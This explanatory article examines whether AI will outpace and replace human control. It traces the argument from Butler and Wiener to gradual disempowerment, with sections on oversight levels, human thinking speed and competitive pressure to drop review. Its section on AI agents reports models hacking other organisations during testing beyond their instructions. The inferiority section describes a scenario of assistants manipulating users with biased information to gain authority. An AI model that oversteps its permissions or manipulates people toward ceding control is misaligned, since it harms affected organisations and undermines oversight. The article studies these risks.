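# Will AI outpace human decision-making and replace human control, and can this be stopped?

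## What is being claimed, and who first claimed it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the common name for computer systems that do work which otherwise takes human thought, such as translating a letter, writing a program or deciding whom a bank should lend to. People have argued since the nineteenth century, long before any such system existed, that machines would one day run human affairs. The argument usually bundles together three claims that can be true or false separately:

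- Outpacing: AI makes decisions faster, in greater number or with better results than people can make or check them.
- Replacement: AI, and no longer people, makes the decisions that determine outcomes, whether or not anyone chose this.
- Unstoppability: nothing that people do can prevent the replacement or undo it.

AI can outpace human decision-making without replacing human control. A satellite navigation unit compares more routes in a second than a driver could check in an evening, but the driver still picks the destination, ignores a turning that looks wrong and can switch the unit off. Even where AI has replaced human control, people may still be able to stop it. Suppose a grocer lets software order the stock, and after some years nobody in the shop knows how much milk to buy. The software now determines what is on the shelves. The grocer could still cancel the subscription and go back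 to counting crates, though a few bad weeks would follow.

AI could replace human control without outpacing human decision-making. A court could hand its bail decisions to a program that makes worse decisions than its judges did, because the program is cheaper. So a test in which an AI system beats human experts is evidence of outpacing, but little evidence about who will be in charge. The claim that these changes can't be stopped is the hardest to establish, because it must hold for every course of action open to people.

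### What it means to be in control

In this debate, human control means people's ability to decide what a system or institution does, and to correct or stop it in time. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) objected that many writers on the loss of control never define control. They define a person, company or state as being in control if it can set goals that it has a plausible chance of reaching, and then reliably reach them. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it comes whatever anyone does, or winning the lottery, because nobody can do it reliably.

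Reaching a goal takes a repeated loop of observing, deciding and acting, an idea that Chin and colleagues took from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Each new observation includes whatever the last action changed, which makes correction possible. A thermostat, for example, measures the room's temperature, compares it with the target, turns on the heating if the room is too cold, and measures again. The goal itself can also be corrected, when someone drops one that has become pointless or out of reach and sets another. A thermostat cannot change its own target, so a person has to turn the dial down in spring.

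Each part of the loop can fail on its own. A lorry driver facing a low sun can't see the road. A drunk driver may see an obstacle and still not steer around it. A sober driver whose brakes have failed can correctly decide to stop but be unable to. Even when every part works, the loop can be too weak or too slow for its surroundings, as when a heater can't keep a house warm in a blizzard or a thermostat takes only one reading a year.

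Control comes in degrees and at different levels. A delivery company sets routes, schedules and bonuses and leaves the driving to its drivers, which works as long as their goals are compatible with the company's where they overlap. People who delegate to AI are in the company's position, so the fact that they no longer make some kinds of small decisions is weak evidence that they have lost control of the large ones.

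The definition is very broad. A court swamped with AI-generated fake evidence has lost some control under this definition, even though no AI has gained any. An example of lost control is therefore not necessarily an example of replacement, which requires that AI make the decisions. Chin and colleagues accept that the potential for loss of control in their sense has existed for a long time. They also cite an objection by Lee (2021) that people never had control and so cannot lose it. This objection applies to absolute control, which no person or institution has ever had, but not to the kind a shepherd has.

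### Approving, intervening and setting the rules

People can oversee automated decisions in several ways. If a bank uses software to send payments, a clerk may have to approve each one before it goes out. Or the payments may go out automatically while a supervisor watches and can freeze them. Or nobody may watch individual payments, and a manager sets an upper limit, decides which accounts are barred, and decides whether the bank uses the software at all.

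In its ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, the European Commission calls roughly these arrangements human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. The official wording is looser than everyday usage, since the reference page *Human Agency and Oversight* describes a human in the loop as able to intervene in every decision, but that person may never do so. In *Human Where?*, Anderson and Fort (2022) traced the history of these terms and of a fourth, human-out-of-the-loop, for systems that run with no person placed to step in.

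Outpacing affects the three people in the bank differently. The software can go no faster than the clerk, so the clerk keeps control but the bank works more slowly. The supervisor lets the software run at full speed, but a freeze helps only if it comes before the money has gone. The manager does not have to keep up with anything, but may hear of a bad rule only after it has done damage in ten thousand cases.

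### AI agents in late 2026

Most of the AI systems now in dispute are built on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text and computer code. An AI agent is one of these models given a goal and tools such as a web browser or an email account. It takes a step, checks the result and chooses the next step without waiting for a person. People therefore control an agent only if they can observe what it does, decide whether to intervene, and act on that decision.

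Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sorted agents by the role that remains for the user. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts their scale, gives the five roles as follows:

- An operator directs all of the agent's actions.
- A collaborator plans and acts jointly with the agent.
- A consultant supplies expertise and preferences while the agent leads.
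- An approver gives a green light in specified risky situations.
- An observer can only monitor.

Such scales are older than AI agents. The framework traces them to the ten levels of automation that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote operation of undersea equipment. In June 2025, Feng and colleagues already placed several agents on sale or in public use, including the programming agent Devin, at the level where the user is an approver. They listed as an open question how to keep users from losing focus and giving meaningless approvals, which would leave them with no control over the agent.

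*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such classifications, cites a 2025 source in listing fully autonomous agents as not yet in operation. Agents have nonetheless gone beyond their instructions. According to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), the AI company Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing. Days earlier, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had revealed that its own system had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Meta reported a similar case in August. Some observers pointed out that people had disabled some of the guardrails in the Anthropic and OpenAI cases. By late 2026, agents could write software and break through another company's computer defences, sometimes when nobody had asked them to, but people still decided whether to run them. Some of the companies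 are aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches or surpasses people at a broad range of intellectual tasks.

### The original texts

Samuel Butler made all three claims before computers existed, in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter printed on 13 June 1863 in *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler was then a sheep farmer on a remote ranch. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of ideas about machines that evolve, counts him among at least three authors who wrote about the subject at length in the twenty years after 1860.

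Butler treated machinery as a new kingdom of life, which had advanced from the lever to the steamship in "gigantic strides" while animals and plants progressed slowly. He wrote that people were giving machines a "self-regulating, self-acting power" that would do for them what intellect had done for humanity. He thought it was "simply a question of time" before people became to machines what horses and dogs are to people. Machines would probably treat them well, he argued, because they would need people to repair them and build new ones.

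Butler then called for the destruction of every machine, though this advice makes little sense if the outcome is certain. He answered that if people find destroying them impossible, their servitude has already begun. That does not follow, because people can depend on something that doesn't control them, as a city depends on its sewers. To get from dependence to replacement, Butler needed to show that machines determine what people do, and he offered only the growing number of workers who spent their lives tending them. The letter is partly a joke (it imagines a fertile union between two steam engines), but later writers took it seriously.

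Alan Turing, the British mathematician, returned to the subject in two radio talks. In one of them, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, given on the BBC discussion programme *The '51 Society* in Manchester, Turing (1951) argued that once machines started to think, they would probably soon surpass human abilities, and so people should sooner or later "expect the machines to take control". Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, lists the passage under a possibly rapid move from machine intelligence to machine takeover. Turing thus inferred that machines would replace human control from his claim that they would probably outpace people. The example of the driver with the navigation unit casts doubt on that inference.

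In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk that BBC radio broadcast on 15 May, Turing (1951) considered keeping the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but left open whether this would work. Even if it did, he said, people "should, as a species, feel greatly humbled" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*).

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded cybernetics, defended Butler's prediction in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He cited Butler and rejected the view that a machine must always remain subject to its maker. His evidence was a checkers (draughts) program that, after ten to twenty hours of learning, played markedly better than the man who wrote it. Machines could therefore outdo people at a task without being more intelligent, and Wiener added that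 people might be too slow to control them effectively. His claim is that machines can outpace people, and that the danger of their replacing human control comes nearer as they improve.

According to the article on the ABC News site, Wiener warned that humans would not be able to stop the machines. His own text makes a narrower claim, that with a fast enough machine "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He was describing a problem of missing information, and he advised being quite sure, before starting such a machine, that its purpose is the one people really want.

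Irving John Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, proposed the mechanism that is central to much of the later debate. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. This process is now called recursive self-improvement. Good's definition guarantees that the first such machine could design better machines than people can, but it does not specify how much better the next machine would be or how long it would take to build, so an explosion does not follow from the definition alone.

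Good was undecided about whether machines would replace people. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he expected people to hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines, followed by either utopia or human extermination. He thought it important to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1965 he called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He also mentioned that the human race might become redundant.

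Good never claimed in the paper that this could not be stopped. He opened by declaring that human survival depends on building the machine early, and he worried that nobody would pay for it. He took an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth 100,000 million pounds to the world, valued the machine at a million times that, and doubted that backers would put up more than 100 million pounds. He also thought the machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century. It did not, which counts more against his timing than against the mechanism he described.

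### Who holds what now

The main positions differ in which of the claims they accept.

- Human minds are too slow to stay in charge. On this view outpacing brings replacement with it, because oversight takes time that fast systems do not leave. Wiener gave an early version.
- Control could slip away without a takeover. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over the work that made people necessary to them. They propose remedies, so they do not hold that it is unstoppable.
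- Nothing can stop it. Technological determinists, who think that technology develops by its own logic and largely fixes the shape of society, can accept all three claims, as Butler did.
- People will stay in charge. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through institutions slowly enough for people to keep control. They reject replacement, and the question of stopping it then hardly arises.
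- Governments and companies can set the course. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. He called on the industry to slow down and outlined a plan for companies and governments, which makes sense only if the outcome is still open.

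## The case that human minds are too slow to stay in charge

Wiener's argument of 1960 begins with a concession. Given enough time, he wrote, people can perhaps come to understand any machine they build. But they may not manage it in less time than the machine takes to do its work, or even within a given number of generations. The rest of the argument follows from this gap:

1. Over a limited range of tasks, machines act far faster and more precisely than people.
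2. A machine may therefore finish a task long before anyone understands how it went about it.
3. People can't usefully criticise what they don't yet understand, so their criticism may come only after it has stopped mattering.
4. Criticism that comes after the damage can't prevent it, and people then control the machine only in theory.

Wiener concluded that people's understanding of their machines must develop in step with the machines' performance. He compared the danger to that of driving a car, which may hit a wall before the driver can react and brake.

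An off switch doesn't solve this by itself, because someone has to know when to press it. Wiener compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which patients have working muscles but can't stand up because they can't feel the position of their bodies. He also recalled the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns. If the boy had needed to search his master's library for the charm that stops the broom, he might have drowned before he found it.

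One of Wiener's examples involves a slow process. A bottle factory that runs for maximum output can bankrupt its owner, who learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Anyone could have watched the bottles coming off the line, but the owner learned about the unsold stock more slowly than it piled up. So the argument is that people can prevent a disaster only if they can notice it, understand it and act before it becomes irreversible.

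To keep control of a faster machine, people must therefore either speed up their own part or delay the irreversible part. A bank that holds every large transfer for a day is delaying the irreversible part, and it can do this without slowing its software's calculations. Wiener was worried about actions that are both fast and irrevocable. His argument is much weaker where people can undo an action, or can delay it without losing the benefit of using the machine.

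### How fast people react and think

Speeding up the human part is difficult because people's reaction speed has low, well-measured limits. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, had 1,469 adults in New Zealand press a mouse button as soon as a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. They took 231 milliseconds on average, or 213 after correcting for equipment delays. A car at 100 kilometres an hour travels about six metres in that time. These times are a minimum, since the volunteers knew what was coming and had nothing to decide.

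People can also keep only a few things in mind at once. According to *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity*, the psychologist George Miller put the limit at about seven items, such as unrelated digits. Nelson Cowan later put it at about four chunks, which are groups that mean something to the person, such as 007. The limit depends on the material. People can recall about eight digits but hold only one or two shaded cubes in mind. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* reports that people recalled about three chunks when experimenters prevented them from silently rehearsing words. A supervisor weighing six interacting faults therefore needs notes, a diagram or a colleague.

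*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gives the most quoted figure for the speed of human thought, about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Zheng and Meister calculated the rate from how many different results a person could have produced in a given time, allowing for how likely each one was. They ignored differences that don't matter to the task, such as how hard a typist hits a key.

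An advanced typist can type 120 words a minute, or 10 keystrokes a second at five letters a word. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit of information, compared with 4.7 bits if all 26 letters were equally likely, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when typing random letters.

Perhaps the fingers are the bottleneck. To test this, Zheng and Meister looked at blindfolded speedcubing, in which a competitor first studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without seeing it. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible positions, or roughly 2⁶⁵, so recognising one of them takes 65 bits. A record holder did this in about 5.5 seconds, at 11.8 bits per second, while the hands did very little. Their other estimates include these:

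| Task | Basis of the estimate | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 letters a second, 1 bit each | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | Measured reading speeds | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | Half-second tests | 30–50 |

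The rates in the table differ by a factor of ten, so "about 10" is only an order of magnitude. Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* gives a narrower range of about 5 to 20 bits per second. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) got a lower number with a different method. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, they varied how uncertain a stimulus was and how briefly people saw it, and estimated from people's errors that they can select and prioritise information at 3 to 4 bits per second.

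Critics mostly object to what the estimate leaves out. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that it omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would make the rate vastly higher. But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Those are the tasks that matter for human control, which depends on conscious work such as reviewing contracts.

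Zheng and Meister also stress that people pursue one train of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another, although a player who could examine them all at once would have a huge advantage. A person overseeing ten fast processes therefore has to switch between them, leaving each one unwatched most of the time.

Elon Musk has said that Neuralink, a company that makes brain implants, is meant to give people a fast enough connection to live in symbiosis with AI. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would still communicate with the computer at about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would work as well. In an interview for The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister added that perception, movement and language all run at about the same rate, so bypassing the fingers or the larynx should gain little. In *More Electrodes,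 Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) is more open to real gains, especially for people with damaged nerves, but expects them to level off because users still have to form each new intention and confirm that it is what they mean. Jiang also notes that nobody has measured whether the brain produces plans faster than the body can express them.

More important for the question of control, the 10 bits per second in Jiang's paper counts only high-level choices. Someone turning a Rubik's cube chooses which face to turn, and trained movements, touch and the cube's mechanics handle the rest. A short sentence can also convey a great deal to a listener who already knows the situation, and a minister can stop years of construction by saying no to a bridge, which takes one bit. So people can control something very complicated through a slow series of choices.

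But that one bit is only as good as the briefing it is based on. If officials have described the bridge wrongly, the minister makes the final decision but still doesn't control the outcome. I wouldn't expect a faster brain to help much, because the minister's problem is knowing whom to believe.

### How fast AI works, and how many copies can run

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs the model GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times its standard speed. A token is a fragment of text, about three-quarters of an English word on average. At one bit per letter, 750 tokens carry very roughly 2,800 bits, so at that speed the model writes about 280 times as fast as the typist. By the reading rates in the table, a person would need one to two minutes to read what it writes in one second. Even at standard speed, the model writes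 at least four times as fast as a person can read.

These figures measure how much text a model produces, and a lot of text may contain few decisions. They still show why a person can't follow an AI agent's work by reading all of it.

Copying widens the gap. A new employee needs years of schooling, while a company that has trained one model can run as many copies as its computers can hold. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated that a company like OpenAI has the hardware for about 7 million "digital workers". Epoch AI called the estimate speculative and gave a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It also noted that AI can't fully substitute for human workers, so the estimate doesn't mean that AI could take over 7 million jobs.

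Companies already run many copies of AI models in parallel. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026, roughly the top 1% of the company's internal users of its coding agent were each running more than 60 hours of agent work a day. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. If 1,000 agents wrote non-stop at the standard speed of OpenAI's model, it would take between 4,000 and 7,000 people to read their output as they wrote it.

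But a formal proof is written in a language that lets a computer check every step, so people need only make sure that the final statement is the theorem they wanted. Here AI outpaces people without escaping their control, because the checking is mechanical. Most work can't be checked this way. OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* describes agents that searched data from millions of brain cells for promising connections. Scientists still have to find out which of these leads are real through laboratory experiments, which can go only as fast as the cells grow.

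More agents do not necessarily make better decisions, either. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubted that running large numbers of agents in parallel would dramatically increase their capability. This matters less for Wiener's argument than it might seem, because a thousand agents can do far more than a person can check even if they are no cleverer than one.

### The argument from inferiority

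Speed is only one way in which AI might be superior. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* covers quality of thought and cheapness as well. (An x-risk, or existential risk, is a risk of human extinction or of some equally permanent disaster.) The argument has five premises:

1. AI systems will become much more competent than people at making decisions.
2. People will therefore probably give AI most decisions where competence matters.
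3. AI systems will often be able to make decisions that nobody meant to give them, because they will be good enough at it to manipulate situations.
4. If AI systems make most decisions, people will lose control of the future.
5. If people don't control the future, it will be bad by human values.

**Premise 1** is well supported for tasks with a clear test of success, such as proving a theorem. Zheng and Meister go further and expect machines to excel at every task people now perform, "simply because their computing power doubles every two years". Computing power alone isn't a good enough reason, since a faster computer can also reach a bad answer sooner. Wiener more carefully thought the brain would long remain better at some level of reasoning, though this level might keep shifting upwards. It has shifted a long way since 1960. When people disagree about what counts as success, such as in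 how to divide an inheritance, it is harder to say what being more competent means.

**Premise 2** moves the argument from ability to authority, and people often reject that move. A surgeon knows more about an operation than the patient does, but the patient decides whether to have it. Many countries let jurors with no legal training decide whether a defendant is guilty. Chess programs have been stronger than the world champion for about two decades, so tournaments ban them. In each case, people care about who decides as well as how good the decision is.

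Authority can also pass to the more competent party without anyone giving it up. Most patients sign the form their surgeon recommends. Wiener made the same point about ancient Rome, where, he supposed, a clever Greek slave must often have dominated a less intelligent owner. He thought people want machines, like slaves, to be both intelligent and subservient, but that they can't fully be both. His example also supports the opposite case, because an owner could still sell a slave who dominated him.

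AI Impacts gives the example of driving, which may soon become disadvantageous and rare for humans. A passenger in a self-driving car no longer steers but still chooses where to go, so the passenger has delegated a task without losing much control. Zheng and Meister imagine that once the last human driver has retired, people could rebuild the roads for machines that think at kilobits per second. They write that humans would then have to stay off those roads, as snails should stay off highways. It would be hard to return to human driving on such roads, but someone would first have to plan, fund and build them, which takes years and gives people plenty of time to object.

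I find the second premise plausible for decisions where people care only about the result and can tell whether it is good. For other decisions, AI gains influence by making better choices, but whether it also gains authority depends on the institution.

**Premise 3** requires more than competence. Chess programs play far better than any person, but they have never tried to take control of anything outside the game. An AI system would have to act on aims that its users don't share, or pursue their aims by means they would have forbidden, to take decisions that nobody gave it. Richard Ngo, whom AI Impacts lists as a probable supporter of the argument, suggested in 2024 that AI assistants could feed users biased information and manipulate them emotionally. Users might then give the assistants more and more responsibility, until they effectively controlled large corporations. The hacking incidents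 that AI companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 are evidence that models sometimes go beyond what people asked of them, but they are weaker evidence for Ngo's scenario, in which AI assistants persuade people to hand over authority.

**Premise 4** equates making most decisions with controlling outcomes. AI Impacts itself gives the main counterargument, which is that people don't generally seem to lose power by owning software far superior to them, even if it makes many "decisions" while carrying out their will. For example, a telephone network decides how to route millions of calls a day without callers losing control of anything important.

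Suppose a woman leaves all the trading in her pension to a fund manager. She can still compare the returns with those of other funds and move her money if she is unhappy. She would lose control of the outcome if she couldn't tell good management from bad, if she couldn't withdraw, or if every other fund did the same as hers. The number of trades she leaves to the manager doesn't affect this.

Ajeya Cotra, another probable supporter on AI Impacts' list, gave an example in 2023 in which the first condition fails. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, with no adult allies. Interviews, trial work and references don't help him much, because a capable fraud would do as well in them as an honest manager. His problem is that he can't judge the people he depends on, not that he thinks too slowly, so more time would not help. The comparison is least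 favourable to people in giving the child no allies, since people can use tests, rival companies and other AI systems to check an AI.

The record of harmless software may also be a poor guide to the future. Paul Christiano wrote in 2014 that direct human control becomes harder when machines do nearly all productive work, including management, investment and the design of new machines. A telephone network does none of this work. People now use it to correct earlier decisions, as when a manager replaces a bad supplier or an investor takes money out of a failing firm. If people delegate this work too, and can't judge the results, premise 4 becomes much more convincing.

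**Premise 5** is a claim about values, and the question of who is in control can be settled without it. AI that had replaced human control might still look after people well, as Butler expected, and people in full control have produced some terrible results. Anyone claiming that the future would be bad would have to argue that the AI's aims would differ from people's in ways that matter.

The premises don't include the claim that people can't stop the process. The second premise is a prediction about what people will choose to do, and they could choose differently, although competition may put those who do at a disadvantage.

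### Why competition makes the human step expensive

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out a limit on how much faster a computer can finish a job if only part of the job speeds up. The formula now known as Amdahl's law is:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time taken by the part that was sped up, and s is how many times faster that part has become. The law applies to any process whose steps follow one another, including one in which AI does most of the work and a person does the rest.

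Suppose an engineering firm takes 100 hours to design a part, with 90 hours of drawing and calculation followed by 10 hours of review by an engineer. If AI does the drawing and calculation 100 times faster, that work takes 0.9 hours, but the review still takes 10. The whole job then takes 10.9 hours, which is about 9 times faster, and even infinitely fast AI could not make it more than 10 times faster. If the review had taken only 1 of the original 100 hours, the same AI would cut the job to 1.99 hours, which is about 50 times faster.

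The engineer's review still takes 10 hours, but its share of the job has risen from 10% to 92%. Before AI, a firm that dropped the review would have cut the job from 100 hours to 90 and worked about 11% faster. After AI, dropping it cuts the job from 10.9 hours to 0.9, making the firm about 12 times as fast. The review catches as many mistakes as before, but a rival now gains a much larger advantage by skipping it.

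Competition can push firms to delegate decisions to AI even if its judgement is no better than that of the people it replaces. A firm's directors may think that an engineer reviews work more carefully than the AI does, but they drop the engineer's review once they believe that the extra mistakes will cost them less than losing customers to a faster firm. Each further improvement in the AI makes the remaining human step look worse by comparison.

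The calculation has limits because Amdahl's law describes the time one job takes, while a firm with a queue of jobs can review several at once. About eleven engineers, each working on a different design, would keep pace with the AI, though the firm would have to pay eleven salaries. The firm could also review only a sample, or only the parts whose failure could kill someone. If reviews are legally required, rivals gain nothing by skipping them. The pressure to drop human review is therefore strongest where each job is urgent and more staff can't shorten it, as in automated trading.

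AI companies face the same constraint in their own research. OpenAI says that AI research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress will probably not keep up with the measured growth in what its agents do. People at the company still set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. During outages, its engineers use the fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol to read logs and help prepare fixes, but remain responsible for judgement and deployment. These human steps slow the process, which is a good reason to keep them but also why a company in a race would be tempted to drop them.

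### Automatic air defence

Armed forces have faced the problem of slow human minds for longer than most. In *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, Bynum recounts that Wiener and several colleagues developed cybernetics during the Second World War while working on a new kind of anti-aircraft gun. A shell takes time to reach an aircraft, so the gunner has to aim at where the aircraft will be, and this became harder to do by eye as aircraft got faster.

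Anti-ship missiles have since shortened the time further. A missile that skims the waves stays hidden below the horizon until it is perhaps 25 kilometres from the ship. At twice the speed of sound, it arrives about 37 seconds later. A sailor could press a button in well under a second, but would first have to notice the missile, check that it isn't a friendly aircraft and work out where to aim. Ten missiles at once would also exceed the four or so chunks of information that a person can keep in mind. Navies therefore fit ships with guns such as the Dutch-designed Goalkeeper, which can detect a missile, aim and fire without human approval.

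They delegated these decisions because people were too slow, not because anyone thought a gun would choose targets better. The delegation is also narrow. People decide where the ship goes, when to switch the gun to automatic, which directions it may fire in and what counts as a threat, and they can make it hold fire. Whether to fight the war remains a political decision.

Wiener thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day decide when to launch nuclear weapons. A machine could not learn this from real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. He warned that if the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points in a way that destroyed the country.

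Even narrow delegation can go wrong when a person still approves each shot. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar. The soldiers had about a minute to decide, and they fired. People had set the criteria for recognising such missiles long beforehand, with months to think about them, but British investigators later found the criteria too broad for the threat that Iraq posed.

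## The case that control could slip away without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could lose control even if no AI system sought power or disobeyed an instruction. This could happen even if people had enough time to make decisions, unlike the Patriot crew, who had about a minute.

People visibly steer institutions by voting and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions have kept serving people only because economies, states and cultures can't run without them. For example, a factory owner who cares nothing for his workers still has to pay them enough to keep them. The argument assumes only that institutions treat people better than they would if people were useless to them, not that they treat people fairly. Once AI does the work better and more cheaply, institutions lose this reason to serve people.

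### The economy

A bakery needs bakers and customers. The bakers can ask for more money or leave, and the customers decide whether the bakery makes rye bread or cake. Across an economy, wages and spending give people a large say in what companies produce.

If AI does the work, wages fall, and workers spend less. Companies then cater to whoever still has money, such as shareholders, governments and other companies. A builder who used to put up flats for office workers puts up data centres instead. More data centres make AI cheaper, so the remaining workers look more expensive by comparison, and a firm that keeps them on out of loyalty loses business to competitors that replace them with AI.

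People might still live well for a long time. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, discussed this in August 2025 with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit. Duvenaud expects most goods and services to become much cheaper at first. He expects the frightening phase to come later, when the machine economy has doubled so many times that land or energy runs short.

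Suppose a family's income doubles while the economy grows a hundredfold. If the price of machine-made shirts stays the same, the family can buy twice as many. But its share of all income has fallen to a fiftieth of what it was, so others can easily outbid it for an acre of land. Duvenaud imagines that it might come to seem selfish for a few people to live on that acre when the same resources could run millions of digital minds.

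### Culture

Ideas have so far needed people to hold and spread them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade sex, had several thousand members in nineteenth-century America and now have a handful, because believers had no children and too few outsiders joined. Beliefs that ruin or kill the people who hold them also tend to disappear. Tom Davidson, a researcher who disputes much of the paper, accepts in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that ideas are constrained in this way and that the constraint would weaken once nobody needed human labour.

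AI systems can write songs and sermons, keep people company, and pass ideas to one another with no person in between, so a harmful idea could persist after the people it harmed have died. Audience taste also creates a feedback loop. Media companies promote whatever holds attention, audiences get used to it, and the companies build their next systems around what audiences now like.

Davidson replies that people would still be the ones paying. When someone ruins their life with addictive entertainment, others can see it and will copy people who are flourishing instead. This should work for harms that people can see in a neighbour, but less well for a taste that everyone acquires together, because then there is no healthier neighbour to copy.

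### The state

A government needs money, soldiers and officials, and has mostly had to get them from its own population. If it treats people too badly, workers strike, taxpayers hide their income and conscripts desert. Duvenaud told Wiblin that Western states had treated people well for two or three centuries "because they've needed us". On this account, democracy spread because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power built better armies and richer economies.

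AI could supply a government's money, security forces and paperwork. People without jobs would then have little left to do politically except campaign for a larger share of what AI produces. Duvenaud expects that if 30% or 40% of the population had time to block roads all day, governments would restrict protest to avoid collapse. They would also have less reason to let people move around freely, since nobody would need to get to work. Wiblin pointed out a tension, because people would be losing their power by being so good at making trouble. Duvenaud agreed that the crackdown would be the immediate cause of that loss.

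Being needed has not always protected people. Caribbean plantation owners depended heavily on enslaved workers, yet worked many of them to death. Those workers could not refuse to work without risking their lives. People are protected when they can withhold something that others need, and AI could take this power away even where striking remains legal. Usefulness is also not the only protection. Rich countries pay pensions to people who will never work again, though pensioners vote, and the workers who fund them expect to draw pensions themselves.

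*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions whether institutions serve people even now. It cites a study in which Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 American policy issues between 1981 and 2002 and concluded that when a majority of citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the majority generally lost. If that is right, Americans had limited influence over policy even while they were indispensable as workers. They would then have less influence to lose to AI, but also weaker means of resisting the loss.

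### How the losses could reinforce one another

In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, written shortly after the paper, Jan Kulveit describes a "shell game" in which people answer a problem in the economy, the state or culture by appealing to one of the other two. When people hear that AI may destroy wages, they often answer that the state will redistribute the money. If someone objects that a state that doesn't need taxpayers may not bother, they answer that democratic culture will make it. If culture is changing too, they answer that there may be an economic solution. Each answer is reasonable alone, but the same change weakens all three systems at once, and each answer relies more on the systems that are left.

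The losses can also feed each other directly. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, win friendlier laws, and replace more workers. *Memetic Capture* (2026) puts culture at the start of the spiral, because culture gives people the values by which they vote and regulate. Its evidence is that social media algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, but it cites only a 2014 work for this. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, adds that governments might not react because they focus on visible emergencies, such as the collapse of an industry, and neglect slow decline.

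People can use one system to repair another, as when voters raise the minimum wage, so links between the systems don't guarantee a collapse. The outcome depends on the size of the knock-on effects. Suppose that people's influence could be measured in points, and that job losses took away 10. If the political and cultural effects then took away another 5, the next round 2.5, and so on, the losses would add up to 20 points. If each round took away as much as the one before, the losses would continue until people had no influence left. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect knock-on effects but don't estimate their size.

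### A government that lives on AI revenue

The table shows where the government of an invented country gets its 100 billion crowns a year, before and after AI replaces most workers. For simplicity, the total stays the same.

| Source | Before (billion crowns) | After (billion crowns) |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on wages | 55 | 10 |
| Taxes on purchases | 30 | 20 |
| Taxes on three AI companies | 3 | 60 |
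| Other | 12 | 10 |

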